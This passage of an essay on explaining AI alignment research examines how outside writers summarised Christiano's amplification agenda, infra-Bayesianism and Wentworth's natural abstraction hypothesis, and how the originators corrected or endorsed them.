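She had decided to be concrete, even if that meant being wrong, so that disagreements would show. This helped a lot to make the corrections useful, because a vague sentence is hard for an originator to correct. Christiano read the first third to half in the summer of 2020 and left 18 comments, fewer than a thousand words in all. The four most substantial are below.

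| Subject | What Nguyen wrote | What Christiano answered |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of the aim | The design should ensure that an AI doesn't make catastrophic mistakes | It is only meant to prevent catastrophic actions that the AI intends |
| Relation to self-play | The agenda seeks a safe version of self-play, in which a program learns by playing against itself | It has no particular connection with self-play; he wants to compete with deep learning in general |
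| Timing | The process could take anything from seconds to millennia | It runs in parallel with ordinary training and takes exactly as long |
| Overstated goals | One system improves itself until it is the strongest AI possible | This is too strong; the goal is the best AI that existing methods, data and computing power can produce |

The mistake about scope would mislead someone judging whether the agenda is worth pursuing. An AI that tries to help can still design a bridge that collapses, and a critic who took Nguyen's sentence at face value would count the collapse as a failure of Christiano's agenda. But a careful reader could catch the mistake, because her summary at the top correctly gives the aim as an AI that never *intentionally* pursues something harmful.

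The mistake about self-play probably came from the AlphaGo Zero comparison. AlphaGo Zero does learn by playing itself, but that is a feature of board games, and Christiano pointed out that a later program, MuZero, uses the same training loop on single-player games. He told interviewers something similar. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* describes the approach as largely based on AI systems that learn, though it may work in other cases. Nguyen mistook an accidental feature of the standard example for an essential one. Experts who choose an example can easily fail to foresee this kind of mistake because they already know which features matter. The mistake would have misled machine learning researchers most, since those who work on language rather than games might have concluded that the proposal had nothing to offer them.

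The last two mistakes in the table seem to share a cause. Nguyen pictured an AI that somebody builds and sets running, and that then improves itself on its own schedule. Christiano was describing a training method, which he hoped people would use every time they train a system with deep learning, and he expected it to yield many separate systems with narrower abilities. In another comment he wrote that the two steps are just programs, which need no AI to run them. Nguyen's picture makes it reasonable to ask whether the process will take centuries, and to worry, as she did, that a rival might invent something better before it finishes, but the question hardly arises for the method Christiano described. He corrected one sentence at a time and never stated the underlying difference, so a reader has to work it out from several comments. Mistaking the method for a self-improving AI was probably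 the most misleading of the errors, especially for the nontechnical readers Nguyen hoped to reach, who wanted to think through the agenda's implications.

Many of Christiano's other comments concern wording, emphasis or credit, and the passages they address would have misled nobody. But one corrects Nguyen's report of his view, from April 2018, that a corrigible AI must also be intent aligned. A corrigible AI is, roughly, one that always leaves people in control, and an intent-aligned AI is one that tries to do what its user wants. Christiano answered that he didn't really think the claim was true, "though I may well have said it". Nguyen may have described the published record accurately but misstated his current view, which she could only have learned from him.

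### The half he didn't read

Christiano's last comment comes just before Nguyen's description of AlphaGo Zero, so he checked her account of the agenda's aims and basic procedure, but not the argument that the procedure could produce safe and powerful systems or her survey of the ways it might fail.

The description of AlphaGo Zero didn't have this problem. One reader who hadn't fully understood the program from Wikipedia wrote that Nguyen's version made it clear immediately. Nguyen had probably learned the subject recently herself, and she was explaining a published system whose workings many people could have checked.

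Her treatment of HCH is less reliable. HCH ("humans consulting HCH") is an idealised version of amplification in which a person can consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, without limit. Nguyen illustrates it with a woman called Rosa who hands parts of a problem to other Rosas. She notes that HCH obviously differs from any real AI system because it consists of humans. But Zhu had written that readers should not picture humans in the boxes, and should think of an assistant that is already corrigible. He said the relation between HCH and the trained systems was very commonly misunderstood, and that he was still confused about part of it. Christiano had endorsed Zhu's FAQ, so it is probably the safer guide on this point.

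Readers raised other problems that Christiano's comments don't settle. One asked how people could still correct the AI, as Nguyen promised in her summary, if AI systems end up overseeing one another, as she suggested in a footnote. In the same footnote, she disagreed with Cotra, who had described amplification as a process that humans direct. Another reader challenged the claim that HCH's final ability doesn't depend on how capable the person at the start is. Nguyen replied that it does depend on how the person reasons, though not on things like their working memory, and added that she might have misunderstood. A third objected that amplification is also supposed to save computation, because the new model learns faster from a strong team's answers than from an unaided person's.

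The two halves look alike apart from the comments. Nguyen worried that people would take the second half at face value and pointed out in a reply that Christiano hadn't read it. She then noticed that her post didn't say so clearly, and the LessWrong version now does.

Readers can't tell whether Christiano agreed with a sentence he left alone or thought it too minor to correct, even in the half he did read. Nguyen warned that his comments didn't mean he endorsed any part of the document. But when a reader asked for his current views on corrigibility, she suggested that they might assume he agreed with whatever he had read and left alone. An endorsement like the one he gave Zhu covers the whole text, but it doesn't show readers where the difficulties were.

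### Why the visible errors helped

Nguyen apologised that the comments made the document harder to read. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, thought they improved it. He found it more useful to see what she had first believed and how Christiano corrected it than to read a corrected text, because this revealed a misunderstanding that was probably common. The moderator who promoted the post to LessWrong's curated list also said that the contrast had helped more in finding the right interpretation than either version would have alone.

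A reader who thinks the agenda is about self-play can read a correct description of it, see AlphaGo Zero mentioned, and notice no conflict. The mistake is much harder to miss when the text states it and then gives Christiano's denial. The previous section's experiments suggest that originators are poor at predicting which mistakes readers will make. When an outsider writes down a wrong reading in good faith, originators can correct it without having to predict it.

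The evidence is two people's impressions, and both already knew the field. Shah had also given Nguyen feedback on the document. A beginner may find it tiring to learn a claim and then unlearn it in the next line, or may remember the claim and forget the correction. The correction may also not be enough. One reader who had seen Christiano's comment on corrigibility and intent alignment still didn't understand how the two differed. Somebody had to give an example, in which a user prefers an agent that acts on its own best guesses and isn't corrigible, because others can then predict what it will do.

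The benefit also depends on the mistake being common. If only Nguyen had misread the timing, printing her version would have distracted everyone else. Zhu had talked to others with similar confusions, so in his question-and-answer format he could choose the widespread ones, phrase each as a question and leave out his own drafting errors. Readers still see a misunderstanding beside its answer, in a text that Christiano had checked in full. This format takes more of the originator's time, since Zhu needed many rounds of clarification to write it.

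### The originator's time

Each of these explanations took some of Christiano's time. He answered Zhu's questions, corrected his drafts, replied inside Yudkowsky's critique, judged the entries for his own prize and commented on the first half of Nguyen's account, all while doing the research that people wanted explained. He left one known error in Cotra's summary and did not read the second half of Nguyen's account. When he announced the prize, he said he hoped that other proponents would eventually join the discussion.

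Four weeks of full-time work is about 160 hours, the same as the distiller's share in the invented example, which also allowed 8 hours for the author's check. There's no record of how long Christiano spent, but suppose a complete check of Nguyen's document would have taken him 8 hours, and that each of his hours was worth ten of hers. The check would then have been equivalent to 80 hours of her time, half as much as the writing. If it spared readers the 160 hours assumed earlier, it was worth finishing. But Christiano would have spent the time for the readers' benefit, so it isn't surprising that he stopped.

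Christiano also spent some of his time repeating points from Zhu's FAQ, which he had endorsed and Nguyen listed among her sources. The FAQ already contains both the warning about humans in the boxes and the correction about scope, that the agenda aims to prevent intended catastrophes and not mistakes. If Nguyen, or a colleague who knew the agenda, had compared her draft with the FAQ line by line, they could have dealt with both points before asking Christiano for anything. That would have left him more time for the questions only he could answer, such as whether he still believed what he had written in 2018.

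## Infra-Bayesianism: originators who now recommend someone else's introduction

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of how an agent can learn and choose well in a world too complicated for it to model. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, developed it with Alexander Appel. They first set it out in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), under the names Diffractor (Appel's LessWrong name) and Vanessa. Like Christiano's proposal, the theory soon attracted outside explainers, some of whom had the originators' help. Kosoy and Appel now send newcomers, at the top of their own introduction, to one that Brittany Gelb began publishing in May 2025.

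### Choosing when the truth is not among the hypotheses

A Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses, each giving a probability to everything that might happen, and shifts its confidence among them as evidence comes in. The usual proofs that such an agent learns to act well assume that one of the hypotheses is true, an assumption called realizability. It fails for an agent in the real world, because the world contains the agent itself and perhaps other agents just as complicated, and the agent can't compute a hypothesis that describes all of that.

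Thomas Larsen, who wrote one of the later introductions, shows what can go wrong in a world made of two bits. Suppose the agent's hypotheses cover the worlds (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0) but not (1, 1), the true one. When the agent sees that the first bit is 1, it becomes certain that the second is 0.

Kosoy and Appel allow hypotheses to be vaguer. One hypothesis might be that every second bit of an endless sequence is 0, with no claim about the others. Mathematically, this is the set of all probability distributions in which those bits are 0. The set is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members, and closed, meaning it includes its boundary. Mathematicians call a set of probability distributions with both properties a credal set. The agent no longer needs an exact description of the world among its hypotheses, only a set that contains one.

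Within a set, the agent has no grounds for calling one distribution likelier than another, so it can't average over them. Kosoy and Appel have it assume the worst. Suppose it knows only that the chance of rain tomorrow, *p*, lies between 0.4 and 0.8. A bet pays 1 if it rains and nothing otherwise, and a safe option pays 0.5 in any weather. The agent chooses the option *a* that has the largest value of

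min E*ₚ*[payoff of *a*], taking the minimum over all *p* from 0.4 to 0.8.

The bet's expected payoff is *p*, which is 0.4 in the worst case, so the agent takes the safe option. A Bayesian who thought every value of *p* in the range equally likely would average them to 0.6 and take the bet. The worst-case agent would also refuse the opposite bet, which pays 1 if the day stays dry, because that bet's worst case is 0.2.

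Readers often object that an agent that assumes the worst will be paralysed, since a meteor might always hit it. Appel answered in the comments under the introduction that the agent assumes the worst only within each hypothesis and holds ordinary probabilities across hypotheses. If it gives 90% to the rain hypothesis above and 10% to a hypothesis in which it gets nothing whatever it does, the bet is worth 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and the safe option 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The second hypothesis lowers both values by the same proportion, so the agent still chooses the safe option.

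In return, the agent gets a guarantee that if the truth lies inside one of its sets, and the sets meet a condition called learnability, it will eventually do as well as an agent that had assumed that set from the beginning.

### The part that is hard to explain

Most of the difficulty comes from learning, which Kosoy and Appel illustrate with a fair coin. The agent sees how the coin lands, says "heads" or "tails", and gets a reward that depends on which of two rules is in force. It doesn't assign probabilities to the rules.

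| Reward | Coin heads, says "heads" | Coin heads, says "tails" | Coin tails, says "heads" | Coin tails, says "tails" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reverse heads | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Before the toss, the agent compares plans. Always saying "tails" is worth 0.5 under the first rule and 0.75 under the second, so its worst case is 0.5. Matching the coin is worth 1 and 0.25, so its worst case is 0.25. The agent plans to say "tails" every time.

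Suppose the coin lands heads. If the agent considers only what can still happen, saying "heads" earns 1 under the first rule and 0 under the second, while saying "tails" earns 0 and 1. Both answers have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan. To recover that reason, it has to count what it stood to earn if the coin had landed tails, which is 0.5 under the first rule and 0.25 under the second after weighting by the one-half chance of tails. Halving the heads payoffs as well and adding these amounts gives 1 and 0.25 for saying "heads", and 0.5 and 0.75 for saying "tails". Saying "tails" now has the better worst case, so the agent keeps to its plan.

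For this reason Kosoy and Appel replace each probability distribution in the set with a pair consisting of the distribution, scaled down according to how well it predicted the evidence, and a number for the value of the branches that didn't happen. A set of such pairs that meets some further conditions is an infradistribution. According to the *infra-Bayesianism* page on nLab, a wiki for mathematicians, infradistributions generalize credal sets, which in turn generalize probability distributions.

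The theory also covers puzzles in which somebody has predicted the agent's choice. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can take only a closed box or also take an open box containing a small sum. A reliable predictor has put a large sum in the closed box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone. Kosoy and Appel treat each possible prediction as a separate environment and give the agent an infinite reward if the prediction turns out wrong. An agent that assumes the worst never expects to get that reward, so it acts as if the prediction must match its choice and takes only the closed box. They call this the Nirvana trick.

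### An explainer who became an originator

Appel began as an explainer. He found Kosoy's scattered posts about an earlier version of the idea interesting and thought a short post collecting them would help people. While he was writing it, the mathematics didn't work out. Kosoy found a more general theory that included the earlier ideas as special cases, and the short post became five months of joint work. By their own account, Kosoy originated almost all of the ideas and theorems, while Appel typed everything and fleshed out the proof sketches.

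Appel moved on to research, as Wentworth expected adjunct distillers to do, before he finished the explanation. The failed write-up revealed a problem in the mathematics, which supports the commenter who doubted that distillation and research are separate activities. But the theory still lacked the short post Appel had set out to write.

The two authors knew their text was difficult. A third person had commented on drafts to make them easier to understand. The authors warned that readers would have to learn many new concepts that build on one another and couldn't do it in one sitting, and they offered a group reading on a chat server.

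Adam Shimi wrote the first outside explanation, a guide to the original posts, five months later, in January 2021. He thanked both originators for answering his questions and commenting on his draft. He thought they supplied intuitions well, and attributed the posts' difficulty to the complexity of the theory and to links to earlier research that they mentioned only briefly. His guide works through the definitions for a finite number of outcomes, where the advanced analysis reduces to linear algebra. He meant it as preparation for the original posts, so readers still had to read them.

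### Demski's advertisement

In March 2022, twelve days before Wentworth's call for distillers, Abram Demski tried to hire someone to help explain infra-Bayesianism. Demski, who also works on theories of rational agents, thought the theory very promising. In *Job Offering: Help Communicate Infrabayesianism* (2022), he wrote that several people he had talked to had "bounced off" the existing write-ups, and that he was tempted to call this a near-universal experience. He had worked carefully through the first three posts and gone back to his notes more than once, but he still couldn't apply the ideas with confidence. LessWrong estimates that those three posts take 82 minutes to read.

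Applicants had to be able to fully understand the mathematics, which meant topology, functional analysis, measure theory and convex analysis, and they needed good judgement about mathematical exposition and skill as editors. Demski expected them to write new explanations from scratch, help with a textbook and an exercise sheet, and edit further posts. One commenter wanted applicants to understand alignment well too, because much of the value would come from showing what the theory was for. The next day, Rogers (2022), in *Infrabayesianism*, passed the advertisement on to an online community of category theorists, describing alignment as a fragmented field with a few very advanced frameworks that only a few people could use.

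Many of the comments were about how to pay for the work. A mathematician who had tried to learn the theory and given up pointed out that the advertisement gave no salary and that outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the theory was worth their time. Somebody suggested a prize instead. Another commenter replied that few people would take on such a long project for a chance at a prize, particularly if it depended on a judge's taste. A third guessed that a few hundred hours of work would need $50,000 to $100,000. Others wanted an FAQ, a recorded talk, a set of worked examples, or a wiki that people could contribute to without understanding the whole theory. The most specific request was for a self-contained article of 5 to 15 pages that gave the main insight and left some things informal.

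The thread also shows how hard the theory was to pass on. One reader, after rereading the posts, still couldn't say in words what an inframeasure was, and guessed that it had to do with Bayesian models of other Bayesian models. Demski corrected this with several clear paragraphs about sets of distributions. But he couldn't remember why one can't just update every distribution in the set, and he claimed that the theory's guarantees had required a good update rule. Kosoy supplied the reason, which the coin example illustrates. She credited an equivalent rule to a 1993 paper by Gilboa and Schmeidler, and doubted that the rule was as necessary as Demski thought. She cared more about finding good learning algorithms, which she had only begun to work on. So in Kosoy's view, Demski was wrong about which part of the theory mattered most, even though he had studied it for its own sake and wanted to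 promote it.

Someone later asked whether the advertisement had led to a hire who produced anything. The reply was only "Yes", with no mention of the person or the work, so the thread doesn't show which of the later explanations, if any, came from the job.

### What the outsiders left out

LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism*, the forum's dated list of posts on the theory, shows the order in which the other explanations appeared.

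| Date | Explainer | Form | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Jan Kirchner | 7-minute post | Pictures and school mathematics |
| May 2022 | Thomas Larsen | 18-minute post | Small examples, then Newcomb's problem |
| September 2022 | Appel, Jack Parker and Connall Garrod | Problem sheet | Readers rebuild the theory themselves |
| September 2022 | Parker and colleagues | Video series | Background first, then the theory and its use in alignment |
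| April 2023 | David Matolcsi | 9-minute post | Non-technical |
| August 2023 | Lorxus | 28-page PDF | Full mathematics in new notation |

Kirchner started with a person looking for a phone in a dark room. The phone may be at either end, and a red light blinks near one of them. Two bell-shaped curves stand for the two possibilities. A setting, *g*, controls how much the person still cares about places that the light has made unlikely. When *g* is 0, each curve shifts much as in ordinary Bayesian reasoning. When *g* is 1, the curve that predicted the light badly can gain weight. Kirchner explained this as caution in situations where a mistake would be terrible.

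Kosoy and Appel have the agent keep track of what the evidence has ruled out for a different reason, which is to let it carry out its own earlier plan, as with the coin. Kirchner admitted to reading their motivation at least twice without understanding even the first part. A reader who learned the theory only from Kirchner's post could mistake it for a method of guarding against rare disasters. The post also left out the Nirvana trick, and its two curves are only the end points of a proper set. One commenter was more confused after reading it and couldn't see how *g* related to anything else. Kirchner agreed that the post was too loose, and explained that a rigorous version would have needed a lot of measure theory.

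Larsen's post went further and pleased readers more. One wrote that infradistributions now felt intuitive. The post simplified mainly by defining an infradistribution as a convex set of probability distributions, which omits the number for branches that didn't happen. When a reader asked for more detail, Larsen gave the fuller version in a comment and said the post was meant only to motivate the basic ideas. In the post's first example of such a set, the agent knows the first bit and is unsure of the second, but the set mistakenly fixes the second.

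Larsen argues that an agent can't hold a complete model of a world that contains the agent, because the model would have to include itself without end. Another reader called this argument more false than true, since a program can print its own source code and a compressed description can be much smaller than what it describes. Larsen's easiest argument to remember is therefore weak, but the conclusion survives because the world may be too complicated to compute, as Kosoy has said in answer to another summary.

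Larsen's readers also raised another version of the meteor question, asking whether an agent whose set contains every possible world would act as if it lived in the worst one. Larsen answered that the set contains almost all distributions, adding "I think". Appel's answer is more useful because it explains why the agent can include such a set among its hypotheses and still choose sensibly.

*Infra-Exercises, Part 1* (Diffractor, Parker and Garrod, 2022) is for people who want to prove things with the theory. Appel thought the existing posts probably weren't the best way to serve them, because people can learn only so much by reading without practice. He had written a problem sheet that leads readers to invent most of the basic theory themselves, but complained that the problems varied unpredictably in difficulty and that he couldn't improve them until somebody worked through them all. Parker,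 Garrod and Larsen did this during a summer research programme and added proof sketches, definitions and commentary.

Parker's team then made the video series, with Appel as mentor. The team estimated that it spent a total of about 400 hours understanding the theory and 320 writing, filming and editing. That is four and a half times the 160 hours allowed for a distiller in the invented cost example. More than half the time went on learning the theory, even though the team could put questions to an originator. Kosoy checked the last four of the eight parts for accuracy, and the first four cover preliminaries that many people could have checked.

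Matolcsi wrote his non-technical explanation as a critic of the theory. Two months earlier he had published a "mostly critical" review of it and a separate post on its performance guarantees, and on the same evening as the explanation he posted an argument that one of the theory's consequences is a problem. He had already had to understand the theory to criticise it, which may be why he could explain it in nine minutes.

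In March 2023, Wentworth offered $500 for an explanation in the language of game theory, and he announced the result in May. Game theory suits the subject because an agent that assumes the worst behaves as if it had an opponent, whom Kosoy and Appel call Murphy. Twelve weeks later, Lorxus (2023) published *Untangling Infrabayesianism*, a "redistillation" of about 12,000 words, and described it as the kind of first draft that might have served as a minimal entry. Lorxus blamed much of the difficulty on the originators' notation, which was often unclear, unintuitive or missing, and told readers that not knowing the original posts well was an advantage. The PDF replaced most of the notation, and Lorxus promised a dictionary between the old notation and the new.

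New notation didn't help people who lacked the mathematics. One reader could follow neither the original nor the redistillation, and asked whether there was a way to understand the theory without first learning topology and measure theory. Another asked for a one-page version, then wrote most of one in the comments and was told it was about right as a motivation. The corrections in the thread all concerned standard mathematics, and any mathematician could have made them. One reader spotted a mistake in the definition of a Lipschitz function, and another a muddled proof, posted in the comments, that some sets have no well-defined size. To correct a claim specific to infra-Bayesianism, a reader would have needed to know the theory already.

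### Gelb's introduction

Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) appeared in five parts between May and December. Gelb already knew the theory, and Parker's team had thanked her for contributing to their project in 2022. In the third part she thanks Kosoy and Appel for "insightful discussions". She falls somewhere between Wentworth's two kinds of distiller, because she wrote under her own name and to her own plan but could consult both originators.

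Her first part gives the motivation, including a thought experiment in which a Bayesian agent accepts bets that together lose money. The second covers ordinary reinforcement learning, the theory of agents that learn by acting and receiving rewards. It defines regret as how much worse an agent does than the best policy for its environment. Gelb waits until the third part to replace single distributions with sets of them, and there she goes back through the second part's definitions one at a time. The fourth applies the new definitions to multi-step decision problems, and the fifth treats Newcomb's problem and similar puzzles.

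For simplicity, Gelb uses only credal sets until the fifth part. In one of her examples, William certainly has two cats, Carl certainly doesn't have two, and nobody knows how many Amalie has. A single distribution describes William, the set of all distributions that give no probability to two describes Carl, and the set of all distributions describes Amalie. Larsen had made the same simplification three years earlier, but he called the result an infradistribution, while Gelb says that credal sets are a special case of infradistributions. Her readers can therefore go on to the full theory without unlearning a definition.

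Kosoy and Appel had introduced the scaled distributions, the extra number and even a version with negative probabilities in their first post. The two introductions are about the same length, since LessWrong estimates 79 minutes of reading for Gelb's five parts and 82 for the originators' first three posts. The accompanying proofs differ much more, at 24 minutes for Gelb and 153 for Kosoy and Appel. These estimates are crude for mathematical text, but they suggest that Gelb made the introduction easier mainly by postponing some material and choosing a different order, and hardly at all by making it shorter.

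In their notice, the originators say they don't currently recommend their own posts as an introduction and suggest Gelb's series instead. They describe the notation as obsolete and the posts as "not optimized for pedagogy", though some results appear only there. This is a stronger endorsement than Christiano gave to any account of his agenda. Because experts often misjudge what newcomers will understand, it is better evidence that Gelb's series is accurate than that it is clear.

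Readers' questions give a little evidence about clarity. In 2022, someone who had tried the original posts was still guessing what the basic object was. Under Gelb's third part, one reader noticed that the set of policies should be a quotient, rather than a subset, of a certain space, and was told this was correct. Two others asked why the definition of regret needs three layers of mixing. These readers understood enough to question details, though they may already have known more mathematics.

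### The writer or the theory

The theory was changing. By spring 2021, one of the originators thought the third original post had aged much worse than the second. In a later review of the introduction, Appel wrote that he could now explain much of the material from scratch better than the existing posts did. The Nirvana trick, for example, had gone from a "weird hack that happens to work" to something that follows once the mathematics is elegant enough. Appel was writing a "living textbook" that he meant to keep updating. In the thread under Demski's advertisement, Kosoy said she didn't yet know which kinds of infradistribution the theory needed. When a reader asked Lorxus for a plain-language version in 2023, Lorxus doubted that one still made sense because the foundations had changed so much.

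Explanations of a changing theory can go out of date before they have saved as much time as they took to make. The video series took 720 hours. If 200 people watched it over its lifetime, each would have to save 3.6 hours to make up for that. If it became obsolete after 40 people had watched it, each would have to save 18 hours. Parker's team expected one video, about a proposal of Kosoy's that was changing quickly, to go out of date, but made it anyway to illustrate how somebody might use the theory.

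But much of what Gelb explains had not changed. Credal sets are older than infra-Bayesianism, and Kosoy and Appel mention them in their introduction before anything more complicated. Gelb notes that one proposition in her third part is a special case of a result in an August 2020 post, and that two other statements come from the same post. A writer with the right skills could probably have produced something close to her first three parts in 2021. Shimi had the originators' help but wrote a companion to their posts. Kirchner and Larsen wrote single posts that covered only the basic ideas. Lorxus knew the mathematics but offered a first draft.

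Uncertainty in the theory may still have delayed explanations of even the simple parts. Someone who explains only credal sets has to assume they are worth learning alone, and in 2022 Kosoy herself was unsure whether they were. Her early work on learning algorithms already pointed toward sets even simpler than credal sets. A paper on that approach followed in 2024, and another on infra-Bayesian decision-making in April 2025, three weeks before Gelb's first post. By then it was much safer for an explainer to leave the harder objects until the end.

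The shortage of a suitable writer therefore probably explains most of the delay for the first three parts, while the unfinished theory explains more of the delay for the last two. Hiring the writer Demski advertised for might have closed the gap sooner. But someone who met his requirements could also have done research on the theory, as Appel's career shows, and a month after the advertisement another post offered a job to a mathematician to do that research.

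## Natural abstractions: outsiders who explained, proved and criticised

Most outside readers of infra-Bayesianism could correct its explainers only on standard mathematics, but some readers of John Wentworth's theory of abstraction learned it well enough to criticise the theory itself. In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) explained his ideas, formally proved two theorems that he had only sketched, and argued that his results supported much less than he had suggested. Wentworth answered them point by point in the comments.

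### The turning gear

An abstraction, in Wentworth's sense, is a summary of one part of the world that keeps only the information that matters to distant parts. A mouse running from a cat needs to know the cat's position and direction, but can ignore the movement of each hair, because the effects of that movement die out before they reach the mouse. In a set of slides, Wentworth proposed that these summaries are usually far smaller than the things they summarise, that most human concepts are such summaries, and that a wide range of minds will arrive at roughly the same ones. He calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis.

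If he is right, an advanced AI will have its own versions of concepts such as "tree", and researchers can hope to find them inside it. In the best case, human values would be among those concepts, and aligning the AI would mostly mean making those values its goal.

In *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, a forum post from early 2022, Wentworth asked what makes the rotation speed of a gear a good abstraction. In any patch of the gear a few nanometres across, the average motion of the hundred or so atoms around the gear's centre gives a fairly precise estimate of how fast the whole gear is turning. Anyone who knows that speed can predict how the other patches move. The speed is therefore redundant information, stored in many places at once. The vibration of a single atom isn't redundant, because it can't be estimated from a distant patch.

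He made this precise with a procedure called resampling. Take a collection of variables, pick one at random, throw away its value, and draw a new value from the probabilities that the other variables imply. After many repetitions, whatever information remains about the starting values was redundant. His simplest example is a coin toss and a written record of it. If the record is always right, either value can be recovered from the other, however many times one is thrown away. If the record is wrong 10% of the time, every redraw has a 10% chance of changing the answer. After ten redraws, alternating between coin and record, the latest value matches the original record only about 55% of the time, hardly better than a guess. Only information that every step preserves perfectly lasts for ever. In a large system, the rest can take extremely long to disappear, and Wentworth simplified the problem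 by assuming infinitely many variables.

His main result was that distant parts of a system become independent once you know the redundant information. Someone who knows how fast the gear is turning learns nothing about the rattling on one side from the rattling on the other.

### Two months of explaining

Wentworth mentioned in *Call For Distillers* that this post was delayed by two months. He already had the rough mathematics and spent that time explaining it. Even then he didn't think the explanation was very good, and he had still not written one that showed why the result was interesting.

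He did not produce finished proofs in those two months. He told readers that he was aiming for "physics-level rigor", that he expected subtle errors, and that he had dealt with difficulties with infinite limits mostly by ignoring them and "hoping a mathematician comes along to clean it up later". He did rearrange the material for the reader's benefit, opening the post with the idea that good abstractions are redundant, though he had thought of it last, after the theorem that led him to it.

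Near the end he wrote that if the proofs basically held up, the first part of his hypothesis, about small summaries, was "now basically proven". In the next sentence he said he had not yet addressed how large the summaries are. Readers who found the gear example easy to follow could miss that remark and think that a result about gears had been proved.

### Nine claims and two proofs

By 2023 Wentworth had written many posts on natural abstractions, each adding a small piece, and had stated most of the mathematics informally. Chan, Lang and Jenner thought readers could easily confuse what he had proved, what he conjectured and what he found intuitive. They split the natural abstraction hypothesis into nine claims and considered which had any mathematical support.

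| Claim | In plain words | Support in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Good small summaries of large systems exist | Some version is uncontentious |
| 1a | Most minds learn part of one fairly small set of abstractions | No theorem |
| 1b | That set is roughly discrete, with gaps between one abstraction and the next | No theorem |
| 1c | A general-purpose mind can learn all of them | No theorem |
| 1d | People and machine learning models both use them | No theorem |
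| 2a | They all derive from redundant information | Informal arguments from two other definitions |
| 2b | Resampling, or a related definition, captures redundancy | Wentworth was less confident of this than of most of the others |
| 2c | Most information is not redundant | No theorem that the redundant part is small |
| 2d | The reason is that influences are local and noise and chaos wash out detail | Informal argument |

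Their distinctions matter because someone can accept one claim and doubt the next. For example, you can work out a gear's speed and temperature from any patch of it, so both are redundant information. The speed multiplied by the square root of the temperature is also redundant, but nobody would call it a natural concept. Claim 2a can therefore be true while 1b is false. The mathematics of the time treated all the redundant information as a single whole and had no way to separate speed from temperature.

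Jenner wrote most of the text and developed the list of claims, Lang wrote most of the mathematical part, and Chan surveyed related research. They met Wentworth to check their understanding and showed him a draft. They separated their account of his views from their criticism and warned that they might still have misunderstood him.

Chan wrote the formal proof of the Telephone theorem, an earlier result that the redundancy post builds on. Let *X*₀ be what happened in one place, and *X*₁, *X*₂ and so on be successive layers around it, each directly influenced only by the one before it. The argument goes roughly as follows.

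1. The amount of information that *X*ₜ carries about *X*₀ cannot grow from one layer to the next and cannot fall below zero, so it approaches some limit.
2. Far enough out, then, moving to a later layer loses almost none of it.
3. So the best forecast of *X*₀ from layer *t*, P(*X*₀ | *X*ₜ), is almost the same as the best forecast from any later layer.

The forecast that settles down in this way is the summary that remains at a distance. Writing the theorem out like this makes it easy to see how narrow it is. It doesn't limit how large the summary is, and it only covers what happens "far enough out". In an appendix, *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, the reviewers used this theorem to illustrate the difference between what a proof implies and what readers may take it to show. For people who didn't want to read Wentworth's posts, they recommended an interview with him, AXRP's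 *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022).

Lang proved the other theorem, which generalises a classical result in statistics. It applies to systems in which each variable interacts with only a few others and a small summary of the data contains everything relevant to some unknown quantity. Most of the system must then follow a mathematically convenient kind of distribution. Wentworth had shown this for one family of models, and Lang made clear that the same strategy works for another.

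Wentworth also told Chan, Lang and Jenner that the first theorem in the redundancy post, from which the post derives its main result, had an incorrect proof sketch and might be false. In 2022 he had announced a proof connecting Lang's theorem to redundancy, but he now thought that the proof was wrong and that the statement itself had an 80% chance of being false. It isn't clear whether the reviewers' questions exposed these errors or Wentworth had already found them. But an independent distiller who worked only from the 2022 posts might have clearly explained a theorem that Wentworth no longer trusted.

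### Four gaps and Wentworth's replies

The reviewers pointed out that the theorems concern infinite distances, while people use abstractions at ordinary ones. A gear's speed matters to someone a few feet away but would be lost in noise to someone in another galaxy, so a theory of what survives at infinity would discard it. Wentworth agreed completely and said that finite versions had been a major focus of his for a couple of months. He later added that they were harder than he had expected when he wrote most of the posts.

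They also objected that the amount of redundancy depends on how one describes a system. Suppose two particles are either both near position +1 or both near −1, each with a small, independent, bell-shaped error. Either particle's position shows which side they are on, so that fact is redundant. But physicists may equally describe the pair by its midpoint and the distance between the particles. Then only the midpoint shows the side, so nothing is redundant. Wentworth replied that the universe strongly favours one way of dividing it up, because influences travel between neighbouring places, and no sensible description mixes the states of distant ones. One reviewer was tentatively sceptical, since describing many particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it seems reasonable. They did not settle this disagreement.

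Another gap concerned the form in which a mind stores information. A cipher can turn a message into a string that fully determines the message, though nobody can recover it in practice. In information theory, which Wentworth used, the string still contains everything in the message. Two minds could therefore hold "the same" abstraction without being able to translate between their versions, but the hope for alignment is that translation will be easy. Wentworth agreed again, and said he had mainly been working on this for the past month.

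Finally, they listed the claims that had no theorem behind them and quoted his "basically proven" remark. Wentworth largely accepted this as well. He said he had been "a bit overexcited". He had long treated deterministic constraints, the kind of summary his theorems deliver, as practically implying small summaries, because that is common in physics. He now thought the implication was arguably untrue in general. He would probably have noticed the problem earlier if he had tried to write down a definition of the summary's size.

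### Precision and delegation

Wentworth conceded less about his method. Chan, Lang and Jenner wanted more precise statements once an idea had been introduced, because a critic can refute a precise claim with one counterexample but has to refute every reading of a vague one. Wentworth answered that he adds formality only when he believes it is the right formality. He thought academics have an incentive to prove complete results about settings that don't match reality, while he was trying to find the right ideas quickly, not to make them easy to defend. He added that it is hard to be precise and readable at the same time.

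His point about premature proofs has some merit. The reviewers themselves advised people to prioritise conceptual problems, such as finite systems and encoding, over formalising more of the existing results. But it doesn't excuse his remark that the hypothesis was basically proven, which he could have left out without doing any more formal work.

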